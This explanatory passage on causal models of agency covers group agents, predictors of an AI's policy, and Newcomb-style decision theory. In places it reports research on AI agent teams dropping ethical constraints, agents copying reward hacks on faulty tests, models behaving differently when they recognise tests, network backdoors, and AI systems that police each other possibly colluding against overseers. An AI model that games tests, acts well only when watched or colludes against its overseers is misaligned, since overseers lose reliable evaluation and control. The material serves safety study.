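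This also makes it easier to look for a group's goal, because a modeller can test different utility functions without redrawing the graph. But even if a group's members all have the same utility, they may not act as one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. As with the forgetful agent that chooses left or right twice, the worse pair of choices also satisfies the best-response formula, so with deterministic rules the game has two equilibria. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice, so the one-agent model fails the consistency condition.

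The result depends on how the agents reason. If each assumes the other will make the best response to its choice, both choose 1, and the one-agent model gives the right answer. Jørgensen and colleagues call this reasoning first mover rationality. The agents can still fail to coordinate when several joint choices are equally good. For example, if they score only by choosing differently, each may consider 0 and 1 equally good, and both may pick 0.

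Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 2, by contrast, assigns decisions to the same agent whenever they share a utility in this way. The abstraction test is stricter because it requires the agents to coordinate as well as one agent would.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Developers who combine many simple systems may want to know that the combination won't become an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 gives conditions for this. Suppose the high-level model is a strong abstraction, and one of its variables represents a group's behaviour. This variable is not a non-trivial agent, meaning one whose behaviour changes with its circumstances, if:

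- each low-level mechanism behind the group's behaviour is independent, so that it keeps the same setting whatever happens to the other mechanisms
- the value mapping never merges different low-level values of the variables that the group's behaviour depends on.

For example, a hundred mice that were born turning right can't form a group that seeks cheese. If someone moves the cheese, no mouse changes its rule, so the group's behaviour doesn't change either. The general proof compares any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, some low-level intervention produces each setting. The group's members respond to their observations in the same way in both cases, so the consistency condition implies that the group does too in the high-level model.

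Suppose people always carry umbrellas in rain and never in snow, and a modeller merges both kinds of weather into "wet". In a warmer year, more of the wet days are rainy, so people carry umbrellas on more of them. The population seems to have adapted, although nobody has changed their rule.

The proof also requires the high-level model to include every adapting variable that influences the group's behaviour, a condition the proposition doesn't state. Suppose the actor is a fixed program that picks the action with the highest prediction from the critic. Its mechanism is independent because the program never changes. If the modeller leaves out the critic, the remaining model still contains a non-trivial agent, because the critic's predictions adapt and the program follows them. Both conditions of the proposition hold, but its conclusion is false.

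This gap matters for the uses that Jørgensen and colleagues have in mind, such as debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would be valuable. But fixing the debaters' weights wouldn't be enough to prove this if they read messages from another system that is still learning.

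### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well a one-agent model describes a group. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. If country c pollutes by q and the world total is Q (no longer the critic's predictions), a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ².

Each citizen gains from the country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and loses from the world's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers a by a different amount for each citizen. The citizens then reach a new equilibrium.

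The high-level model replaces each country's citizens with one agent that has a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Setting the derivative to zero gives its best response:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

A neural network learns the intervention mapping, which translates changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' values of A/B. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

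| Voting mechanism | Error of baseline | Error of one-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honesty the best strategy. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. This sum has exactly the same form as the country's utility, so the one-agent model is correct by construction, and the remaining error comes from the network's learning. The result for median voting is more informative because a country that adopted its citizens' median choice was not guaranteed to behave like an agent.

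Under a random dictator, each country follows the preferences of one citizen picked by chance. After each draw, the country acts exactly like an agent with the dictator's utility, so the poor result doesn't mean that it is divided. The network has to predict the country's behaviour without information about who the dictator is. The test also scores single outcomes, whereas the consistency condition compares distributions. A high-level model that included the draw might do much better.

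The simulation shows that people with different goals can act as one agent, and that whether they do can depend on how they combine their choices. It can't show how often AI systems will do so. The researchers knew the citizens' utilities, gave the countries a utility of the same form, and assumed that everyone reaches an equilibrium, which learning systems may never do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that Q-learning, which finds an optimal policy for a single agent under modest conditions, can cycle when several agents use it. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't represent such cycles.

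### Groups of language models

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with goals different from their members' goals. Experiments with language models have found that groups behave differently from their members, but this is weaker evidence of such agents than a test for a shared goal would provide.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of the same model on consulting and software tasks. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals and worse on ethics, which was scored from 0 to 1. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and the ethical constraints got lost. Agents also stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and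 single models fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting but stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap.

Copying can also change a group's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time alone, but 94% of the time after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The models' weights were fixed, so the agents were responding to what they read. Each could copy a cheat without sharing a goal with the others.

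In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination more directly. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjusted in the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target. Riedl measured whether the agents' guesses together predicted the group's next move better than each agent's guesses did separately. They did so under every prompt, but the agents developed stable, complementary roles aimed at the target only when the prompt gave each of them a persona and told it to think about what the others might do. This measure can detect an integrated group, but it doesn't test whether the group would adapt if its actions had different effects.

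Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to language models in future work. Shen and colleagues' news task would be a suitable place to start. In that task, a team builds a program that selects 50 articles from a collection to get as many views as possible, and false stories in the collection tend to get more views. An experimenter could change how many views each kind of story gets, run the team again, and check whether a single utility function for the whole team predicts which articles its program selects. The team would have to see the new data before writing the program so that it could adapt.

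## Modelling a predictor that reads the agent's policy

An AI agent's decision rule is stored in files that other people can copy, and anyone who has the files may be able to predict what the agent will do. These predictions can affect what happens to the agent. For example, a company might not release a model that it expects to misbehave, and a trading program might refuse to deal with another program that it predicts will cheat. The agent's decision rule then affects the outcome both through the agent's actions and through others' predictions of those actions.

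### Copies, code and weights

People are hard to predict in this way. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a near-perfect prediction of someone's choice would require a detailed simulation of their thoughts, and that quantum physics rules out a perfect one. Digital computers, however, copy data exactly. If an AI agent's surroundings are digital too, a predictor can copy both the agent and its surroundings, run them on a faster machine, and see the agent's choice in advance.

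AI companies already do something similar. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted frequency of an undesired behaviour was typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly tenfold. Much of the error came from differences between the simulated and real surroundings, such as web searches that returned different results. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

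Predicting a network's output from its weights without running it is much harder. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of networks with about 2,000 parameters. It predicted their outputs with 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary code split the calculation into steps and combined the results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated a network's average output from its weights more efficiently than running it on many inputs. Their results are for wide networks with random weights, not trained ones.

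A predictor can matter even if it is sometimes wrong. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an AI agent dealing with its own programmers has to take into account that they know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

### Newcomb's problem in three graphs

The standard example of such a situation is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player can take one or both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and left it empty if it expected the player to take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor is right 99% of the time.

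*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives three graphs of this problem. In each, D is the player's decision, P is the prediction (which also determines what is in the opaque box), and U is the money the player gets. All three contain the arrows D → U ← P, but they differ in how they connect the decision to the prediction.

The simplest graph adds the arrow D → P, which represents the correlation correctly but isn't causal. One-boxers find the million 99% of the time and two-boxers 1% of the time. Suppose half of all players one-box, so the opaque box is full half the time. If someone forces a random player to take one box after the prediction, the player finds the million with probability 0.5, whereas a causal arrow would imply 0.99. The reverse arrow, P → D, isn't causal either, because secretly changing the prediction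 wouldn't change the player's choice.

A modeller can make every arrow causal by adding a variable for the player's predisposition, with arrows to both D and P. Forcing the player's decision then cuts the arrow from the predisposition to D without changing the prediction, so the model gives the right answer of 0.5. However, the graph doesn't specify what a predisposition is or how anyone could measure or change it.

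The mechanised graph replaces the predisposition with the decision rule, and has an edge D̃ → P̃ because the predictor responds to the player's rule. The value of P̃ is the probability that the predictor fills the box, which is 0.99 if the rule is to one-box and 0.01 if it is to two-box. The edge goes to P̃ rather than to P because each object-level variable has only one mechanism as a parent.

Unlike a predisposition, an AI agent's decision rule is something that researchers can measure and set, at least in simple cases. Setting the rule has a very different effect here from forcing a single choice:

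| Intervention | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Force the choice after the prediction | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Set the rule before the predictor reads it | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the first row and worse by $979,000 in the second. Decision theories disagree about which comparison a player should use.

Kenton and colleagues' framework allows the edge D̃ → P̃. In Hammond and colleagues' version, only decision rules can have causes, so the modeller would have to treat the predictor as a second agent that gains utility from being right.

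If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the modeller can also include the copy's choice as a variable. The rule D̃ then has arrows to both the copy's choice and D, like the single rule of an absent-minded agent. The copy's choice has an arrow to P. If the modeller leaves the copy out, the graph has the edge D̃ → P̃ again.

### When the player sees what is in the box

In the transparent version of the problem, the player can see into both boxes before choosing, so there is an information edge P → D. The player's rule now has to cover two possible observations, a full box or an empty one. The problem also has to specify what the predictor predicts.

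Suppose the predictor tries to predict the act itself, and fills the box if and only if it expects the player to one-box. A player can follow the rule "one-box only if the box is empty". This player takes both boxes if the predictor fills the box and takes one if the predictor leaves it empty, so the prediction is wrong either way, and no predictor can be 99% accurate about this player. Neal points out that the opposite rule, "one-box only if the box is full", makes either prediction come true.

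The graph of this version has a cycle, because the act depends on what is in the box (P → D) and the box's contents depend on the act (D → P). A cycle can make sense between rules, as in the hiring game, but isn't allowed between object-level variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that the contradiction doesn't depend on treating the arrows as causal. An accurate predictor requires Pr(full | one-box) = 0.99, but if the player one-boxes only when the box is empty, this probability is zero.

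The same difficulty arises if the predictor runs a copy of the player. To predict the act itself, the predictor would have to show the copy the box as it will really be, and that depends on what the copy does.

The predictor can avoid this by asking what the player would do on seeing a full box. It shows the copy a full box and fills the real one if the copy takes only that box. The prediction now depends on the rule, so the graph has the path D̃ → P̃ → P → D and the arrow D̃ → D, with no cycle. A player who one-boxes only if the box is empty would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so the predictor usually leaves the box empty. The player then takes only that box and gets nothing. This doesn't falsify the prediction, which was about what the player would do on seeing a full box.

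Others have dealt with the contradiction by banning players from following such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on its decision. Onlookers therefore can't check every prediction by watching the game. If the box is empty, they don't see what the player would have done with a full one, so they need a copy of the player or access to its rule to check the prediction.

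### The payoffs of the four rules

Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate about what the player would do on seeing a full box. There are four rules without randomness:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
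| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

The predictor considers only how the player responds to a full box, so most of the payoff depends on that response. The response to an empty box doesn't affect the prediction, so a player who sees an empty box gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. That gain is worth $10 on average to a player who would one-box on seeing a full box and $990 to one who wouldn't.

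The best rule requires an act that looks wasteful when the player chooses. A player who sees a full box could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and the rule is to take only that one, for $1,000,000. But a player who would take both rarely sees a full box, because the predictor leaves it empty 99% of the time.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Write α for the predictor's accuracy, M for the million and K for the thousand. The best rule that one-boxes on a full box earns αM + (1 − α)K, and the best rule that two-boxes on a full box earns (1 − α)M + K. The two are equal when

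α = M/(2M − K) = 1,000,000/1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025.

A predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is therefore enough to make one-boxing on a full box the better rule. The break-even accuracy in the opaque version is (M + K)/2M = 0.5005. It is a little lower in the transparent version because a player who would one-box on a full box can still take the thousand when the box is empty.

| Accuracy | Best rule that one-boxes on full | Best rule that two-boxes on full |
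|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 60% | $600,400 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The break-even point is low because the million is a thousand times the sure payment. If the transparent box contained $100,000, the break-even accuracy would be about 52.6%, or 55% in the opaque version. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal, who favours two-boxing when the predictor doesn't simulate the player, thinks many people would still take only one at that accuracy.

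A predictor can also be better at recognising one kind of player than the other. Suppose it fills the box with probability a for players who would one-box if they saw a full box, and with probability b for those who wouldn't. The first group does better if aM + (1 − a)K is greater than bM + K, which simplifies to b < 0.999a. A predictor that fills the box for 10% of the first group and 5% of the second meets this condition, although it is wrong about 90% of the first group.

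### Agents that randomise

Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so even an exact copy can give a different answer. If an agent one-boxes with probability 0.9, a single run of a copy matches its choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A predictor that runs the copy many times can estimate the probability and always guess the more likely act, which is right 90% of the time.

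A single run of a model can contain more information than its final answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict from one of a model's reasoning traces how often the model would give the same answer again. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same traces. Each forecaster started from the weights of the model it was predicting, and the method worked much less well without those weights.

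Randomising doesn't remove the edge D̃ → P̃, because the probability of one-boxing is part of the agent's decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues suggest representing the randomness as something the agent observes before it chooses, which adds a variable with an information edge to D. Most predictors can't see the random draw, so this variable has no edge to P. If a predictor controls the agent's random number generator, it can see the draw and predict each act, so the diagram needs an edge from the draw to P.

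The problem also has to specify how the predictor treats an agent that randomises. Nozick stipulated that it leaves the box empty. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a predictor of accuracy α reads the probability p that the agent one-boxes, and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

With the usual prizes, an opaque box and α = 0.99, the agent's expected payoff is $11,000 + $979,000p, so it does best by always one-boxing. Suppose instead that the predictor only predicts whether p is above one half, and is right 99% of the time. An agent with p = 0.51 then expects $990,490, slightly more than an agent that always one-boxes, because it collects the extra $1,000 with probability 0.49.

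Randomising also changes what an agent can learn from its own act. In one of Neal's examples, half of the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor knows which group each player is in. It predicts each player's more likely act and is right 80% of the time. A player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full, even if the random draw comes out as taking both boxes. In the graph, knowing D̃ blocks the path D ← D̃ → P̃ → P, so the act carries no further information about the prediction.

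### Predictors that see only part of the policy

The predictor in the transparent version needs only the part of the rule that gives the agent's response to a full box. A modeller can show this in the graph by splitting D̃ into one variable for each observation and drawing an edge to P̃ only from the variables that the predictor reads.

For AI systems, the part of the policy that the predictor doesn't read may be the system's behaviour outside tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the paper behind OpenAI's method, that models can generally recognise safety evaluations as tests. Suppose that an agent one-boxes whenever it recognises a test and two-boxes otherwise, and that the predictor sees only the tests. The part of the decision rule that governs the agent's real choice then has no edge to P̃. If the predictor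 is 99% accurate about the tests, the agent earns $991,000 on average in the opaque version, $1,000 more than an agent that always one-boxes.

The predictor can restore the edge by making its tests look like real use, since a rule has to treat identical observations the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

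Realistic tests still miss responses to inputs that nobody tries. For example, someone can give a network a backdoor by training it to misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. Running a copy without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor, but the weights contain the whole decision rule. Kabra and colleagues therefore trained a second weight reader on networks with harmless defects and tested whether it could recognise backdoors. Given one clean network and one with a backdoor, this reader rated the backdoored network as more suspicious 93% of the time for a standard type of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types that included disguised ones. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks.

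A predictor may also have an old version of the policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who obtains an agent's original code, and the agent can then modify itself. In the graph, the old rule has arrows to both P̃ and the new rule, and only the new rule has an arrow to D. Intervening on the new rule therefore does not change the prediction. But a predictor that works out how the old code would modify itself can still predict the new rule correctly.

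### Predicting from past behaviour

Many predictors cannot access the agent's code or weights and must rely on its past behaviour. If the agent used the same rule in the past, D̃ has an arrow to its past choices, which have an arrow to P. The edge D̃ → P̃ disappears, because P̃ is now a fixed method of predicting from a record. Changing the agent's rule today changes its choice but not its record, so the prediction stays the same.

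An agent that plays repeatedly also has an ordinary causal reason to one-box. If the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing today gives up $1,000 and puts $1 million in tomorrow's box. Neal excludes this reason from the standard problem by assuming that players care only about the money from a single game.

A record of past behaviour may not cover the new situation. A player that has seen only empty boxes has given no direct evidence of what it would do with a full one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on predicting an agent's behaviour in new situations from such a record. These limits apply even if the agent always picks what it believes is best and knows the true effects of its actions in the environment where people observed it.

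In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of its patients have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A second drug then gives every patient that blood pressure. The original 40% contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's overall advantage in success rate. But the data don't show how the other 60% would respond to the treatments with their blood pressure changed, and they could add or subtract up to 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

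If 80% of the original patients had had that blood pressure, the known advantage would have been 0.4 and the unknown part at most 0.2, so the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give a general inequality for when an observer can rule out at least one decision. They also prove that if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from the agent's past behaviour.

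Some predictors use the behaviour of similar agents instead. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared 15 ways of predicting how often a language model would do things like give in to pressure or misuse a tool. The average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's actual behaviour. The correlation was about 0.3 for predictions by an analyst model that read the model's own record, and 0.04 for the model's description of itself. The reliability of the average of other models varied, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.89 across nine evaluations.

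In the graph of such a predictor, D̃ and P̃ have a common cause, such as similar training, and no edge between them. Neal gives the human example of a town of Norwegian and Italian families, where an unknown mixture of upbringing, religion and reading lets a predictor reach 80% accuracy. If half the town one-boxes, one-boxers get $800,000 on average and two-boxers get $201,000. But if someone changed a randomly chosen resident's decision rule, the prediction would stay the same, so that resident would get $500,000 on average by one-boxing and $501,000 by two-boxing.

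## Decision theories as different calculations on one graph

A player facing Newcomb's boxes has to decide what to hold fixed when comparing the options. MacDermott and colleagues show that the main decision theories can all use mechanised graphs, and that they differ mostly in which node they condition or intervene on. Write obs for what the agent has observed before choosing. The three best-known theories then maximise different quantities:

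- Evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises E[U | D = d, obs], so it picks the act that would be the best news.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) maximises E[U | do(D = d), obs], so it picks the act with the best effects.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], so it picks the rule that it would be best for every instance of the agent to follow.

FDT is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed it as a replacement for the other two.

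### Newcomb's problem

In the version with an opaque box, the player has no observation to condition on. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let p be the player's probability that the opaque box is full.

| Theory | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-box |
| CDT | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | Two-box |
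| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-box |

Conditioning on the act leaves every arrow in place. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing rule, which makes it likely that the predictor filled the box, so information passes along the path D ← D̃ → P̃ → P → U. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from D̃ to D. The box then has the same chance of being full whichever act the agent takes, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction.

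EDT and the calculation with do(D̃) give different answers when the rule and the prediction are linked only by a common cause, as in Neal's town of Norwegian and Italian families. EDT recommends one-boxing there because one-boxers are richer on average, while intervening on the rule favours two-boxing.

Defenders of CDT argue that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the player does now can change that. Critics reply that people who follow CDT almost always leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with $1 million. Some causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because the predictor responds only to what players will do, not to how they reach their decisions.

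Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed to argue that CDT has a deeper problem. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether the man will stay or flee to Aleppo, and will wait in that city. The man can buy a coin for $1 and toss it to choose a city. Death predicts everything perfectly except the toss of this coin. The man values his life at $1,000. Without the coin he is sure to die, and with it he has a 50% chance of surviving, worth $499 after the $1 price. But CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice. One city must then seem at least 50% safe, which is worth $500 or more, so CDT recommends against buying the coin. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

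### Ignoring what the agent has seen

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box if it expects the player to one-box on seeing it full. When the player sees a full box, CDT and EDT both compare $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, so both recommend taking both. EDT recommends one-boxing in the opaque version, but here conditioning on the box's contents blocks the path from the act to the prediction. FDT compares whole rules without conditioning on the contents. The best rule that one-boxes on a full box earns an expected $990,010, compared with $11,000 for the best rule that doesn't.

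MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it selects D̃ and doesn't condition on the agent's observations. Both changes are necessary, as the causal calculations for a player who sees a full box show:

| What the player evaluates | Conditioning on the full box | Not conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|
| The act, do(D) | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 |
| The rule, do(D̃) | Two-boxing is better by $1,000 | One-boxing on a full box is better by $979,010 |

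A player who evaluates rules but takes the full box as given excludes the cases in which a two-boxing rule leads to an empty box. Ignoring the observation but still evaluating acts cuts the link between the choice and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection", a common name for the same idea that describes only the change from evaluating acts to evaluating rules.

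The main argument for updatelessness is about commitment. Before the game, a follower of CDT or EDT would choose to sign a binding promise to one-box on seeing a full box. An updateless agent gets the same benefit without signing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. Once in town, the passenger gains nothing by paying, so a follower of CDT or EDT would refuse, and a driver who foresees this leaves them in the desert. The problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes.

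Updateless agents also have no reason to avoid information, whereas EDT agents sometimes do. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) gives an example in which experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player pays them $1. An EDT agent pays, because it would take both boxes if it knew the contents, and a reliable predictor would therefore have left the opaque box empty.

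The difficulty is that an updateless agent sometimes accepts a sure loss for the sake of something it knows didn't happen. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a rule of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021), Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a further problem. An agent that ignores what it has learned needs some earlier set of beliefs to reason from, and it is unclear which beliefs those should be, or whether a realistic agent has them at all.

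### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. A theory is evidential if it conditions, causal if it intervenes in an ordinary causal model, and functional if it intervenes in a "logical-causal" model. It is also either updateful or updateless. They use "EDT" and "CDT" for the updateful evidential and causal theories, and "FDT" for the updateless functional theory.

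| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D, obs] | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D), obs] | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(D), obs], logical-causal | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| D̃] | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(D̃)] | One-box | One-box | Defect |
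| FDT | E[U \| do(D̃)], logical-causal | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateful FDT intervenes on the act and still one-boxes in the opaque version, because its model reverses the arrow between D̃ and D. Choosing an act then logically affects the rule, which affects the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier work that proposes exactly this theory.

Updateless CDT has a longer history. For example, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a "policy-based" causal theory that does not condition on certain observations. Barnett considers it especially suitable for AI systems, since others can copy them and read their code.

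Updateless CDT agrees with FDT about both kinds of boxes and disagrees with it only in the last column. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updatelessness, rather than an unusual notion of causation, explains why FDT one-boxes in the transparent version.

### Playing against a copy

Two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. They can't communicate, but each knows that their shared code will give them both the same policy.

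We can draw the graph of this game in two ways. In the physical version, the source code S is a common cause of the agent's rule D̃ and the twin's rule. Intervening on D̃ changes the compiled code on the agent's own machine and doesn't affect the twin. In the logical-causal version, an edge runs from D̃ to the twin's rule, because intervening on D̃ means changing how the source code compiles everywhere. We write p for the probability that the twin cooperates when the agent's choice doesn't affect it.

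| Calculation | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on D or D̃ | 2 | 1 |
| Intervene on D or D̃, physical graph | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Intervene on D̃, logical-causal graph | 2 | 1 |

Updatelessness makes no difference here because neither agent observes anything before choosing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor physically reads the rule, so the physical and logical-causal graphs are the same, and updateless CDT can one-box.

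Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both are working and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They call this subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence, such as both calculators happening to be pink, where painting one green wouldn't change the other. An FDT agent thinks of its choice as the result of a calculation that its twin is also doing.

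A causal theorist can reply that the physical graph gives the right answer about every physical intervention. If someone reprograms one agent to defect after the code has been copied, the other still cooperates and the defector gets 3. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, but say that a programmer writing the code for both agents should make them cooperate. Ordinary causal reasoning justifies that advice, since the programmer intervenes on S, which affects both rules. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent that is already running should reason as though it were choosing for one machine or for both.

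EDT can favor cooperation even if the twins don't match perfectly. If the other agent makes the same choice 90% of the time, EDT values cooperation at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher value whenever the agents match more than 75% of the time. Two AI systems trained in similar ways might match this often without sharing any code.

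This matters for safety methods in which AI systems police each other. MacDermott and colleagues point out that several such proposals rely on an equilibrium in which every system defects against the others, for example by reporting their misbehaviour. Systems that reason as in the first or third row of the table might instead cooperate against their overseers.

### Learning what a choice would affect

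Each theory needs a different kind of evidence. An EDT agent can watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they observed, what they did and how well they fared. A CDT agent needs the results of an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experiment assigns decision rules instead of acts.

MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody can describe the corresponding experiment for FDT, even in principle. An experimenter can edit the code of one twin or of both and observe the results, but both edits are physical interventions. The results don't show which intervention an agent should imagine when it considers choosing differently. A theory of logical causation would have to specify this, along with which other programs would change when the agent's does.

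Yudkowsky and Soares, who support FDT, acknowledge that learning subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Part of the difficulty is that a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Supposing that a program that outputs "defect" had output "cooperate" is therefore supposing something logically impossible, like a different sum for 6,288 + 1,048. Soares and Levinstein add that there is no full theory of when two different programs are similar enough to count as computing the same thing. They respond that the right answer is clear in the problems they discuss. That is true of exact copies, but the answer would not be clear to an AI system dealing with a rival company's model.

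MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT instead. It needs only the correlations between decision rules and outcomes, and it gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems in the table. They think it is probably adequate for both making decisions and analysing the incentives of machine learning systems.

### The smoking lesion

The suggestion depends on how seriously one takes the cases where the two theories differ. The best known is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and others 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. If exactly those with the lesion smoke, conditioning gives an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, the same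 figures as in Newcomb's problem. Intervening on either the act or the rule leaves the chance of cancer unchanged, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead. CDT and FDT therefore recommend smoking, while EDT seems to recommend refraining.

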